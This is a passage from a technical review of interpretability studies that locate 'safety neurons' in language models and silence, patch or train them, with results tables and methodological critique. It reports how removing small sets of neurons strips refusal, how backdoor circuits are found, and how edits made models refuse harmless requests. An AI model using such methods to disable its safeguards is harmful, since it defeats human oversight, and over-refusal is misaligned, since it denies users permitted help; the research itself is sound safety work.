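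The ranking was also stable, with the selected neurons overlapping by more than 95 per cent across five training runs with different random seeds. That rules out an accident of one run, but a stable ranking can still be wrong. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) found in *Faithfulness to Refusal* that ranking units by raw activation size is almost perfectly reproducible but tracks causal importance poorly.

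### Restoring safety and removing it

Patching from a safer model shows that the copied activations are sufficient to restore most of the safety gain. It does not show that the neurons are necessary in the safety-trained model, and the activations also carried results that the rest of that model had computed. Readers sometimes wrongly conclude that 5 per cent of a model's neurons hold 90 per cent of its safety, so that silencing them would remove it. Chen and colleagues encourage this misreading by concluding that "safety alignment indeed relies on these sparse safety neurons".

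Another experiment in the paper comes closer to testing whether the neurons are necessary. Chen and colleagues trained another version of each model to be helpful, and found about 15,000 neurons that ranked highly for both safety and helpfulness. They copied these neurons' activations from the helpful model into the safety-trained one. Llama 2's harm score rose by 9.7 points and Mistral's by 7.4, which removed roughly all of the benefit of safety training on BeaverTails. Gemma's rose by 2.8 points, which removed about half of the benefit.

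So the safety-trained models did depend on what these neurons were doing, but they may not have depended on the neurons being active. The replacement activations came from a model trained to give people what they ask for and may have pushed towards compliance, whereas a silenced neuron pushes in no direction.

The training method also limits what can be concluded about other models. Chen and colleagues used (IA)³, which multiplies activations by learned factors and leaves the underlying weights unchanged, and they applied it only to the MLP layers. Each neuron therefore kept the same output vector, so a given change in its activation had the same direct effect before and after training.

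This made the comparison unusually clean, but it also meant that training could make models safer only by increasing or decreasing neurons' activations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that copying enough activations was therefore bound to restore the safer behaviour, but they discovered how few were enough. Developers usually update all of a model's weights, including those in the attention layers. Some of the safety gain could then lie outside the neurons' activations, and Chen and colleagues say that the effect of updating all the weights on safety neurons is unknown.

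### Food words and shared neurons

A search by meaning would have missed the neurons that Chen and colleagues ranked highest. They projected the output vectors of leading safety neurons in Llama 2 onto the vocabulary and found no safety-related content among the promoted tokens. One neuron promoted food-related words, another conjunctions, and a third closing brackets.

Most of the neurons Chen and colleagues list are in the last few layers, where plain projection is fairly reliable, so the method of reading probably doesn't explain their result. However, the lists leave out the lowest-ranked tokens, which a neuron promotes when its activation is negative. Chen and colleagues contrast their result with Lee and colleagues' toxicity neurons in GPT-2, whose output vectors promoted curses and slurs. They suggest that general safety involves a more complicated mechanism than avoiding toxic words,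 and say they have found which neurons affect safety but not how.

Chen and colleagues repeated the neuron ranking after training on seven sets of preferences covering safety, helpfulness, reasoning and extracting information from text. The rankings for safety and helpfulness were closely correlated, while those for the other skills were much less similar to them.

Copying the shared neurons' activations from the helpful model into the safety-trained models made them more helpful but less safe. Copying in the opposite direction made the helpful models safer and somewhat less helpful. Chen and colleagues think this explains the "alignment tax", the loss of helpfulness that often accompanies safety training. In their view, helpfulness and safety need different activations from the same neurons.

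This is plausible, and it makes "safety neuron" a doubtful name. A neuron changed by both safety and helpfulness training may control something more general, such as how readily the model complies with requests or the style of its answers. The lower correlations with reasoning make it unlikely that any training would change these neurons, but they don't show that the neurons are specific to safety.

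### Harmful prompts against harmless ones

Outsiders rarely have a version of a commercial model that differs only in its safety training, so they can rarely compare the two. Comparing neuron activity across prompts requires only one model, but information about harmfulness is present nearly everywhere in a network. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from neuron activity whether Llama 2's answer would be harmful. On test sets it had not seen in training, its accuracy averaged 79.4 per cent with 1,500 safety neurons and 78.8 per cent with 1,500 random neurons.

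Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, introduced a method for choosing neurons by this kind of contrast, which they call contrastive neuron attribution. The name is slightly misleading, because attribution normally means estimating a component's contribution to an output, and this method looks only at activity. For each neuron it takes the activation at the last token of every prompt and calculates

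δ = (mean over harmful prompts) − (mean over harmless prompts)

The method ranks all the neurons in the model by the absolute value of δ and keeps the top 0.1 per cent. Unlike Chen and colleagues' change score, δ is an average of signed differences, so a neuron that is much more active on half the harmful prompts and much less active on the other half can have a δ near zero.

A ranking by raw difference also favours neurons with large activations. If a neuron averages 50 on harmless prompts and 53 on harmful ones, its δ is 3, the same as for a neuron that goes from 0 to 3. The first neuron is probably doing something the model needs for all text. Herring and colleagues therefore ran a varied set of prompts and excluded any neuron that was among the most active 0.1 per cent on at least 80 per cent of the prompts. This filter makes it less likely that silencing the chosen neurons will break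 the model, but it could discard a neuron that is highly active on most prompts and still important for refusal.

The remaining difference may still reflect the subject of the prompts. The paper's examples include a harmful question about picking a lock and a harmless one about baking a cake. A neuron that responds to locks would have a large δ on that pair even if it were just as active on a harmless question about fitting a new front door. Averaging over many pairs reduces the effect of such coincidences, but it can't remove a difference that runs through the whole list, such as crime-related words shared by the harmful prompts.

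The chosen neurons were mostly in the last layers. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 87 per cent of the top 200 were in the final three layers. The share was similar for neurons chosen by contrasts for two tasks unrelated to safety, at 86.5 per cent for naming capital cities and 82.5 per cent for subject-verb agreement. The late position is therefore not evidence that these neurons are specifically involved in refusal.

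### Silencing the chosen neurons

Herring and colleagues then set the chosen neurons' activations to zero in eight instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests and, usually, to refuse some of them. They counted refusals on 100 harmful prompts from JBB-Behaviors, a standard benchmark.

| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90% | 34% | 62% |
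| Llama-3.2-3B | 84% | 47% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 34% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86% | 18% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93% | 12% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 58% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87% | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78% | 8% | 90% |

The reduction fell short of 50 per cent in the two models with three billion parameters, although Herring and colleagues summarise it as over 50 per cent across all the models they tested. There is no clear trend with model size, and the difference between 36 and 98 per cent within the Qwen family has no obvious explanation.

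Unlike Chen and colleagues' main experiment, this one tests whether models need the neurons to refuse. Refusal fell when the neurons were silenced, so most of these models needed them, as a group, for many of their refusals. General damage is unlikely to explain the drop, because the models remained fluent, with little repetition, and their accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed within one point of normal.

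The paper doesn't report what happens after silencing the same number of random neurons in the same layers, so it is hard to know how much the ranking contributed. Silencing random neurons had no effect in Chen and colleagues' work, and perhaps it would have none here either. But the chosen neurons are unusual in two ways unrelated to harm, since most are in late layers and many probably have large activations. The fairest control would match them on both. The neurons that Herring and colleagues had already found for capital cities would have been a convenient first control.

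The exact refusal rates are also less certain than they look. In a second set of runs on 100 harmful prompts, Llama-3.2-1B refused 43 per cent before any intervention, compared with 90 per cent in the table. Herring and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the smaller set of prompts they used to choose neurons in those runs, but the choice of neurons can't affect an unaltered model. Something else must have differed, such as the prompt formatting or the scoring. The reductions are still too large and consistent to dismiss because of this discrepancy.

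### Fewer refusals without much more harm

Herring and colleagues also had another language model rate the answers with StrongREJECT, a rubric that scores compliance with a harmful request from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). After the intervention, scores rose by an average of 6 per cent for the Llama models and 31 per cent for the Qwen models. Refusals fell by an average of 54 percentage points for Llama and 67 for Qwen.

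Herring and colleagues do not explain the gap, but the most likely reason is that the two measures count different things. They measured the refusal rate in the second set of runs with a keyword classifier, which detects typical refusal phrases. It counts any answer without those phrases as compliance, even if the answer is vague, wrong or evasive, whereas a judge with a rubric gives such an answer a low score. If this explanation is right, silencing the neurons sometimes changed how the model worded an answer more than whether it withheld help.

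We can roughly estimate the gap if we assume that 6 per cent means 0.06 on the scale from 0 to 1, and that the whole rise came from prompts the Llama models had stopped refusing. Those prompts are about 54 in every 100, so their answers gained an average of about 0.06 ÷ 0.54 = 0.11 each. This means most of the new answers contained little that the judge considered harmful. The same calculation for Qwen gives 0.46, so its new answers were much more often real compliance.

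Keyword scoring can also overcount refusals. Herring and colleagues compared their method with a steering vector added to the residual stream. At full strength, the vector made some models so incoherent that the classifier counted their output as refusals, and Qwen2.5-1.5B appeared to refuse every prompt.

### The same contrast in base models

Base models provide the best test of whether a large activation contrast indicates that a neuron controls refusal, because they have had no instruction tuning and most of them rarely refuse anything. Herring and colleagues applied the same procedure to the base version of each of the eight models and found neurons with similar activation differences, again mostly in the late layers. They report that silencing these neurons could change the text's wording or its angle on the topic but didn't change refusal.

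If this is right, a neuron can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones without having any effect on refusal. No method can find refusal neurons in a model that doesn't refuse, but ranking the base models' neurons by their measured effects would have shown that there was little to find. Ranking by activation difference always produces a top 0.1 per cent, and nothing in the differences indicated that the neurons selected from the base models would be ineffective.

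"No change" is too strong a summary of the results for the base models. Six of the eight refused fewer than 15 per cent of the harmful prompts to begin with, which left little room for a fall. In the other two, refusals fell from 35 to 21 per cent (Qwen2.5-72B) and from 20 to 16 per cent (Qwen2.5-7B). The first drop is larger in relative terms than the one in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, though with 100 prompts, chance could account for part of it. Nous Research, the company where Herring and colleagues did the work, summarizes it in *Model Neuroscience* with the more careful phrase "little behavioral change".

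Amplifying the neurons is a better test, because a low refusal rate can rise much more than it can fall. Amplification made a refusal firmer in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B but never produced one in the base models. There are few published examples, and amplification can also damage a model. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, for example, began to repeat itself. Nous Research lists the question of why amplification degrades the output when silencing doesn't as open. Even so, the amplification results suggest more strongly than the refusal rates do that the base models' neurons detect something about the prompts without controlling refusal.

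Herring and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes the function of an existing structure, turning neurons that distinguish between prompts into a gate for refusal. Their evidence supports this for layers at most, not for individual neurons. In the two pairs of models they examined closely, only 17 and 28 of the instruction-tuned model's top 200 refusal neurons were also in the base model's top 200. That overlap is well above chance, but most of the neurons were different, so the experiment doesn't show that the same neurons acquired a new function. Testing that would require silencing the same individual neurons in both the base model and the instruction-tuned one.

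Chen and colleagues' results suggest that base models can already turn the right activations into safer answers. When they copied the 20,000 neurons' activations from the safety-trained Llama 2 into its base version, the harm score on BeaverTails fell from 2.2 to −7.2. They infer that base models already contain safety neurons and that safety training uses them. This is compatible with Herring and colleagues' finding that amplification failed in base models. Multiplying a neuron's activation strengthens its existing pattern, while Chen and colleagues supplied a pattern shaped by safety training and updated it at every token.

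The point at which researchers measure activity matters too. Chen and colleagues tried choosing neurons by comparing their two models at the last token of the prompt, where Herring and colleagues measure, instead of over the whole answer. Patching these neurons worked nearly as well in the fine-tuned Llama 2, but in the base version it lowered the harm score only to −1.8. Neurons that differ just before the answer begins may be enough to make a model refuse if it already refuses some requests, but other models seem to need guidance throughout the answer.

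Comparing activity takes little compute, so it can be used to narrow the candidates before testing each neuron's effect on refusal. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of ten models that process images as well as text, uses a linear probe trained on neuron activity to reduce about a million candidates to about a thousand. The researchers then replace each remaining neuron's activation on harmful queries with its average on safe ones, and measure how much the probability of refusal drops. They accept a neuron only if its drop stands out statistically from those of 300 control neurons that the probe did not select.

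## Choosing neurons by their estimated or measured effect

Silencing each neuron of Llama-3.1-8B in turn on a hundred harmful prompts would take about 46 million runs, and would still miss neurons that matter only in combination. Researchers therefore either measure the effect of removing a neuron at a point where doing so takes little compute, or estimate the effect by attribution. Either shortcut can change which neurons they select.

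### Measuring removal at the layer

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, measure how far the output of a neuron's own layer moves when the neuron is silent. They use "neuron" for any row or column of a weight matrix, in attention as well as in the MLP. If *h*(*x*) is the vector that the layer produces for query *x*, then

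importance = length of [*h*(*x*) without the neuron − *h*(*x*)]

A neuron counts as a safety neuron if its importance reaches a fixed threshold on every query in a set of harmful queries. The method requires no correct answers or judge, and it can process many neurons in parallel.

Silencing an ordinary MLP neuron subtracts *a* × *o* from the layer's output, so the neuron's importance is the size of *a* times the length of *o*. The direction of *o* doesn't affect the score, so a neuron that writes a lot to the residual stream scores highly whether it pushes towards refusal, compliance or neither. In the toy model described earlier, neuron A scores 4.0 × 0.90 = 3.6 and neuron B scores 1.0 × 0.81 = 0.8, although only silencing B stops the refusal. The definition also doesn't use harmless queries, so a neuron that is active on all kinds of text can reach the threshold.

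The neurons nevertheless mattered a great deal for refusal. Zhao and colleagues silenced about 0.5 per cent of the neurons in three chat models and scored the answers by keywords. The table gives the percentage of harmful queries that the models did not refuse, averaged over three test sets.

| Model | Intact | Safety neurons silenced | Random neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4.2 | 87.2 | 6.0 |
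| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 19.0 | 82.8 | 21.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36.7 | 86.5 | 38.6 |

Average accuracy on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, fell by at most 3 points, about one point more than after silencing random neurons. So most of the models' refusals depended on these neurons as a group, but the models could still do other tasks without them.

In Llama 2, 77 per cent of the safety neurons were in attention, which has fewer than half as many parameters as the MLPs. Silencing the safety neurons in the first third of the layers was enough to break refusal almost completely in Llama 2 and Mistral, while Llama 3 required silencing those in the first half. Chen et al. and Herring et al. found most of their neurons in the last layers, but they ranked neurons by differences in activity, and Chen et al. looked only at MLPs. The sets of safety neurons for English, Italian,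 Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese typically overlapped by less than 30 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues say only that their random neurons were equal in number to the selected ones. A random draw from the whole model would be much less concentrated in early attention layers, and refusal may be sensitive to any damage there. A layer-matched random control tests this by silencing the same number of randomly chosen units in each layer, so the two interventions differ only in which units they affect. Chen and colleagues used such a control, and *Perturbation Probing* (2026) drew random neurons from the same layers as the selected ones.

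Zhao and colleagues also trained the safety neurons, updating only those neurons in a single pass through 50 examples of refusals. They then tested the models with direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak. The average success rate of these attacks fell from 65.5 to 2.0 per cent in Llama 3 and from 70.8 to 4.5 per cent in Mistral. In three base models, which had answered nearly everything, it fell to between 5 and 14 per cent. Accuracy on other tasks held steady or rose slightly. They compared their method with circuit breakers, a different training method that did about as well on the chat models and badly on the base models. Giving the same training to an equal number of random neurons would have been a better test of the selection.

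The last experiment by Zhao and colleagues makes it doubtful that the neurons serve only safety. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on arithmetic problems raised the success rate of direct harmful requests from 0 to 41 per cent. To limit this, they ran the same search on Wikipedia text to find the neurons the model relies on for text in general. They then confined the safety training to safety neurons outside that group, and the rate after arithmetic training was 26 per cent. They say they couldn't get it to zero because too few safety neurons lay outside the group. Their definition of safety neurons doesn't use harmless queries, which makes that overlap likely.

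### Safety minus utility

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, had already tried to remove this overlap. Their study covers only two Llama 2 chat models, so it is now mostly of historical interest, but Eswar and colleagues still use a version of its central step.

Wei and colleagues estimated removals from gradients. For a single weight *w*, the estimate is

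effect of removing *w* ≈ | *w* × slope of the loss at *w* |

Here the loss covers only the answer to a prompt, and the slope is how fast the loss changes as *w* changes. One backward pass, as used in training, gives the slope for every weight. Wei and colleagues calculated the scores twice, once on harmful instructions with refusals and once on ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They selected the weights that ranked highly for safety but not for ordinary tasks. They called these weights safety-critical neurons, though each is a single entry in a matrix.

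When Wei and colleagues removed the top safety weights without the subtraction, the model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six multiple-choice tasks fell from 0.58 to about 0.35, roughly the level of guessing. With the subtraction, removing less than 3 per cent of the weights weakened refusal nearly as much and left accuracy above 0.5. So a ranking on safety data alone had mostly found weights that the model needs for coherent text. Wei and colleagues also noted that the top safety and utility weights overlapped more in attention than in MLPs, which makes it harder to regard Zhao and colleagues' attention neurons as specific to safety.

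Wei and colleagues also tried choosing attention heads by probing. Probes on more than half of the heads could separate harmful from harmless instructions with over 95 per cent accuracy. For the same loss in the model's accuracy, removing the best-scoring heads weakened refusal less than removing the weights left after the subtraction. As in Herring and colleagues' results for base models, these components detect harmfulness but are not mainly responsible for refusal.

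Wei and colleagues also froze the safety-critical weights and fine-tuned the rest of the model on 100 ordinary examples. This fine-tuning raised the attack success rate to 0.94 without freezing and to 0.89 with two thirds of all weights frozen. Freezing helped only when the fine-tuning was very light. They suggest that fine-tuning builds new routes around the old mechanism. If so, weights that are necessary for refusal in one version of a model may not give anyone control over refusal in the next.

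The formula takes the absolute value of the estimate, so a weight that works against refusal can score as highly as one that supports it. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) keeps the sign in its defence, which retrains models to spread refusal over more neurons. The paper's ranking starts with the neurons whose removal should weaken refusal and leaves out those whose removal would change the loss without weakening refusal.

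### When a slope misjudges a removal

Multiplying by the slope assumes that the refusal score keeps changing at the same rate as the activation falls to zero. The table shows two ways the refusal score might depend on a neuron's activation *a* if nothing else in the model changes.

| | Score levels off | Score starts late |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal score | *a*, up to a maximum of 1 | 0 until *a* = 1, then *a* − 1 |
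| Current activation | 2 | 1.2 |
| Slope at that point | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient estimate (*a* × slope) | 0 | 1.2 |
| Real loss from zeroing the neuron | 1 | 0.2 |

In the first case, the gradient estimate misses the neuron completely, because a small change in its activation doesn't affect the score, but removing the neuron eliminates it. In the second case, the estimate is six times too large. Refusal may well behave like the first case. When a model refuses an obviously harmful request by a wide margin, small changes in activation have little effect on the refusal score, even though the refusal depends on the neurons that produced the margin.

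The first case comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, who devised integrated gradients as a remedy. Instead of the slope at one point, the method uses the average slope along the way:

attribution = *a* × (average slope as the activation rises from 0 to *a*)

In the first case the slope is 1 for half of the way and 0 for the other half, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. In the second the slope is 1 for only the last sixth, so the attribution is 1.2 × 1/6 = 0.2. Both values match the effect of actually removing the neuron. The method takes more computing time because each point along the way needs its own gradient calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues typically used between 20 and 300 points.

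With several neurons, integrated gradients may not match the effect of silencing one. Suppose that two neurons each have an activation of 1 and that the refusal score is their sum, again up to a maximum of 1. Silencing either neuron alone changes nothing. Integrated gradients raises both activations from 0 together, finds a slope of 1 until each reaches 0.5 and a slope of 0 after that, and so gives each neuron 0.5. The method is designed so that the attributions add up to the total change in the score, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. This divides credit sensibly but poorly predicts what happens when a researcher silences one neuron.

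Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also divides up the score, but it works backwards from the output. In the toy model, the refusal total of 1.9 consists of 0.2 from neuron A, 0.8 from neuron B and 0.9 from everything else. Each of these amounts is called relevance. LRP then splits B's 0.8 among the units that produced B's activation, in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats this layer by layer towards the input. In principle, the relevance at every layer adds up to the same total.

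LRP needs a special rule for gated neurons, whose activation is the product of two factors. If the gate's factor is 2 and the other factor is 3, the activation is 6. Multiplying each factor by its slope gives 2 × 3 = 6 for the gate and 3 × 2 = 6 for the other factor, a total of 12, which counts the activation twice. The usual rule gives each factor 3 instead. Other rules treat the scaling in normalisation layers and the attention pattern as constants. These rules make the calculation more stable, but they are conventions, and a different set would produce somewhat different relevances.

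LRP's coefficients can estimate effects far more accurately than plain gradients. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared both with real activation patching on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the gradient estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the real effects, while the LRP estimates had a correlation of 0.956 and needed no more passes through the model. The comparison used whole MLP outputs, and the estimates could be less accurate for individual neurons. The task also has a single correct next word, whereas a refusal can begin in many ways.

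Sundararajan and colleagues criticize LRP because its attributions depend on how a network is built, so two networks with identical outputs on every input can receive different attributions. This is a serious problem for identifying which words in a prompt mattered, but less serious for finding neurons, because researchers then want to know how one particular network is built.

An estimate can also miss important components in ways that more careful averaging at one neuron wouldn't reveal. *AtP* (2024) identifies two causes. When attention is saturated, the slope is a poor guide for the same reason as in the first column of the table. When a component's positive and negative effects nearly cancel, a small error hides it. The paper recommends patching random groups of the components with low estimates to bound how much the method could have missed. A search for refusal neurons could easily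 include that check.

### Learning which units to remove

In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) attach an on/off switch to every unit instead of scoring each one. They train the switches by gradient descent while keeping the model's weights fixed. Each switch has an adjustable number and is on when that number is above a threshold. Because a threshold has no useful slope, they treat it as a straight line in the backward pass, a standard technique called the straight-through estimator.

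The method trains two sets of switches together. The first has to leave a small circuit that refuses harmful requests by itself. The second has to leave almost the whole model, with its ordinary abilities but without its refusals. Penalties keep the first small, the second large and the overlap low. The same scheme works for backdoors, which are behaviours planted by fine-tuning and set off by a trigger phrase, with changes only to the training examples and target outputs. Because the switches train together, the method can also find units that matter jointly, which removing one unit at a time can't do.

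For one backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B, removing 0.42 per cent of the neurons reduced the trigger's success rate from 100 per cent to 0, and to 0.4 per cent on a different dataset. For refusal, Yu and colleagues removed 3.03 per cent of the attention heads and 0.79 per cent of the neurons, which raised the attack success rate, as judged by a separate safety model, from 0.8 to 96.9 per cent. This result partly reflects how well the training went, since the units were selected for exactly this effect on similar prompts. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents and a harder test, the rate rose from 7.9 to 81.5 per cent. MMLU fell by 5.5 points, more than in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

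The evidence that the small circuit can refuse by itself is weaker. Yu and colleagues kept only 0.32 per cent of the heads and 1.38 per cent of the neurons, and no attack succeeded. But a network that has lost about 99 per cent of its units may be unable to give a useful answer to anything, which would also stop every attack. They recognise this problem elsewhere in the paper. When they left out the straight-through estimator in a backdoor experiment, the attack success rate and the arithmetic score were both zero, and they attributed this to collapse. Examples of the small circuit answering harmless requests would be more convincing than a low attack success rate.

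The circuit that refuses and the units whose removal stops refusal cannot be the same set, because their sizes differ. The paper uses one name for both, so readers could easily mistake them for a single circuit that is both necessary and sufficient. The attack success rate also depends on the type of unit removed. When Yu and colleagues put switches only on neurons, a term they extend to units inside attention, removing 0.32 per cent of them raised the rate to 96.1 per cent. With switches only on whole attention heads, it reached 60.2 per cent.

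### An audit of seven rankings

Eswar and colleagues compared seven ways of ranking units, using the same intervention for each. They define a "neuron" as a row of a weight matrix and remove it by setting the row to zero. In an MLP's gate or up matrix, this makes one of the two factors in an ordinary neuron's activation zero, which silences that neuron at every token. A row of the output matrix instead holds one coordinate of every neuron's output vector, so removing it sets that coordinate to zero in everything the MLP adds to the residual stream.

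One ranking uses integrated gradients, another uses LRP, and a third, called the consensus, averages their ranks. The others use mean activation, weight size, the product of weight size and activity (a pruning method called Wanda) and random numbers. Eswar and colleagues first tested the rankings on text prediction rather than safety. They zeroed the 30 per cent of rows that each ranking placed last and measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts text well. If a ranking correctly places the least important rows last, zeroing them should raise perplexity only slightly.

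The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which had a perplexity of 10.6 when intact. Stability is the correlation between the rankings from 8 and 128 text samples, where 1 means an identical order.

| Ranking | Stability | Perplexity after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 66 |
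| LRP | 0.913 | 830 |

The first two rankings left the model worse than guessing uniformly among Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens, which would give a perplexity of about 128,000. They were also the most reproducible, probably because the size of weights and activations hardly depends on the text, so a few samples are enough to fix the order, even if that order is wrong. But LRP was the least stable of the three attribution rankings and also did the most damage, so a less stable ranking is not necessarily better.

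Eswar and colleagues put more weight on the gap between this result and the perplexity after zeroing the top-ranked 30 per cent of rows. That perplexity was in the hundreds of thousands or millions for every ranking, including the random one. We learn little from differences between models that are all completely broken, so the damage from zeroing the supposedly unimportant rows is the more useful measure.

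### Removing compliance to install refusal

The second test concerned refusal, and it ran in the opposite direction from most of the work on safety neurons. Eswar and colleagues looked for rows that push a model towards compliance and zeroed them, to make the model refuse more. They started from the refusal margin at the end of the prompt and used attribution to find each row's signed share of it. A row with a negative share favours compliance. They then calculated

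score = (push towards compliance on harmful prompts − push towards compliance on matched harmless prompts) − penalty for importance to ordinary text

Each term uses the row's rank within its layer. The first subtraction cancels what the harmful and harmless prompts share. The penalty serves the same purpose as Wei and colleagues' subtraction of utility, and without it the model's general language ability collapsed.

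Each test used 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts covering hate, crime, adult content, and medical and legal advice. A classifier labeled each answer as a refusal or not. These are the shares of harmful prompts that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused after each edit.

| Ranking | Hate | Crime | Adult | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.824 | 0.908 | 0.486 | 0.742 | 0.480 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.844 | 0.838 | 0.544 | 0.576 | 0.540 |
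| Consensus | 0.846 | 0.948 | 0.534 | 0.798 | 0.382 |
| Random | 0.384 | 0.298 | 0.054 | 0.120 | 0.066 |
| Mean activation | 0.124 | 0.080 | 0.008 | 0.026 | 0.036 |

The unedited model refused 0.488 of the hate prompts and 0.024 of the legal ones. Attribution raised refusal to between 0.82 and 0.95 on hate and crime, while the model refused at most 0.08 of the matched harmless prompts. Each attribution figure is the best of at least 36 settings that stayed within limits on over-refusal and perplexity, so it is somewhat optimistic. Neighbouring settings gave results within about 0.1 to 0.2 of it.

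Zeroing the rows with the highest mean activation cut refusal of hate prompts from 0.488 to 0.124. Eswar and colleagues explain that some of these rows support refusal. This selection method was unlikely to work, because the size of an activation doesn't show whether a row promotes refusal or compliance. The result is still a warning against ranking rows by activity alone, since a researcher who mistook these rows for ones that promote compliance would have made the model less safe by removing them.

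Zeroing random rows also lowered refusal on hate, from 0.488 to 0.384, so unselective damage can weaken refusal by itself.

### Controls, overlap and costs

Eswar and colleagues tested whether attribution had found rows that mattered or only the right layers. For LRP's edits to Llama-3.1-8B, they built three layer-matched random controls for each of the five subjects. The choice of rows clearly mattered for hate, where the selected rows produced a refusal rate of 0.814, compared with an average of 0.274 for the controls, and for crime, where the rates were 0.926 and 0.264.

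The gaps for medical and legal prompts may partly reflect damage to the control models, which refused less than 0.01 of them. The edits for these prompts zeroed about a tenth of all rows. In the first test, zeroing a random tenth of the rows in the smaller Llama-3.2-3B raised its perplexity from 13 to about 7,000, and a model that damaged can hardly write anything, including a refusal. Only the selected rows were chosen with the penalty that protects ordinary text. A fairer control would draw random rows from those that the penalty leaves eligible.

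Eswar and colleagues also conclude that refusal is concentrated in the MLPs, because 77.6 per cent of LRP's top rows in Llama-3.1-8B came from gate and up matrices. The concentration is real but mild, because those matrices contain about 67 per cent of all the rows in the ranking and would supply that share of the top rows by chance.

LRP and integrated gradients both installed refusal, but with largely different rows. Of all the rows in either method's top 1 per cent, only 3 to 6 per cent appeared in both. Two random lists of that length would share about 0.5 per cent, so the overlap isn't due to chance, but it is far too small to treat either list as showing where refusal happens. Integrated gradients won nine of ten comparisons on the two smallest Llama models, while on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each method won five of ten. The rows also depended on the subject. In Qwen3-8B, the lists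 for hate and crime overlapped considerably, as did those for medical and legal advice, but the two pairs overlapped little with each other.

The edits made the models refuse more harmless requests that look harmful. On OR-Bench-Hard, which contains 1,000 such requests, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate rose from 0.30 to between 0.57 and 0.88. One edit to Qwen3-8B, aimed only at crime, raised the rate from 0.60 to 1.00, so the model refused practically every request. This increase had not appeared on the matched harmless prompts, presumably because they were too obviously harmless. Zeroing the rows seems to have made the models generally more likely to treat requests as harmful, without making them better at recognising harm.

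The edits also impaired arithmetic. The unedited Llama-3.1-8B solved 51 per cent of the GSM8K problems. After the hate and crime edits it solved between 17 and 29 per cent, although perplexity rose by no more than 4 points. LRP's medical and legal edits reduced the score to zero. A small rise in perplexity is evidently not enough to show that an edit has left a model's abilities intact.

The measurement is also circular, because Eswar and colleagues chose the rows by their effect on tokens that open a refusal, such as the first token of "Unfortunately", and the classifier that judged the answers responds to the same kind of phrasing. A model that had learned only to begin like a refusal could satisfy both the selection criterion and the classifier. They consider this unlikely because the effect carried over to SorryBench, a benchmark with 45 categories of harm, where refusal on hate and crime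 reached 0.76 to 0.98. But the same classifier scored those answers, so the new prompts show that the edit generalises to other requests but give little evidence of whether the model withholds help or just sounds as if it does. Eswar and colleagues acknowledge that a judge less dependent on stock phrases would be the definitive check.

The audit doesn't establish whether refusal depends on any particular rows. Eswar and colleagues write, "We make no claim of necessity or uniqueness". By a "faithful" ranking they mean only that zeroing its top rows has the intended effect and zeroing random rows in the same layers doesn't. Even testing whether these rows are necessary would only show whether the model needs them to comply. To find out which rows it needs to refuse, a researcher would have to select rows with the opposite sign and measure how much refusal remains without them. Eswar and colleagues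 note that their method could be reversed to do this, and they have withheld the code and any lists of rows that would remove refusal.

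## When a neuron's meaning and its effect on refusal differ

Most searches for safety neurons select by one criterion, meaning or effect, and never check the other. The studies that measured both found some neurons with an obvious safety-related meaning but little effect on refusal, and others that seem to be about something else but still affect it.

### Selective units in image networks

The question is older than the search for refusal neurons. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked it about three image classifiers. One recognised handwritten digits, one sorted the photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes, and one sorted those of ImageNet into a thousand. They gave each unit a score for class selectivity:

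selectivity = (*m* − *n*) / (*m* + *n*)

Here *m* is the unit's average activity on the class that activates it most, and *n* is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, while a unit that is active only on cats scores 1.

They then set each unit to zero and measured how much worse the network classified test images. In the digit network, selectivity hardly predicted the damage (rank correlation 0.095). In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage than removing unselective ones. Selective units were no more important than others in the ImageNet network either. DeepMind (2018), where the researchers worked, wrote in its summary that "cat neurons" may be easier to interpret but aren't more important.

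Activation contrast is much like a selectivity score with two classes, harmful and harmless, so this result is a fair warning against treating contrast as a measure of importance. But the experiment could easily have missed the importance of selective units, because it measured damage over all classes at once. If a network lost its only detector for one of a thousand classes, its average performance would barely change. Refusal is a single behaviour, so a study that measures it directly avoids this problem.

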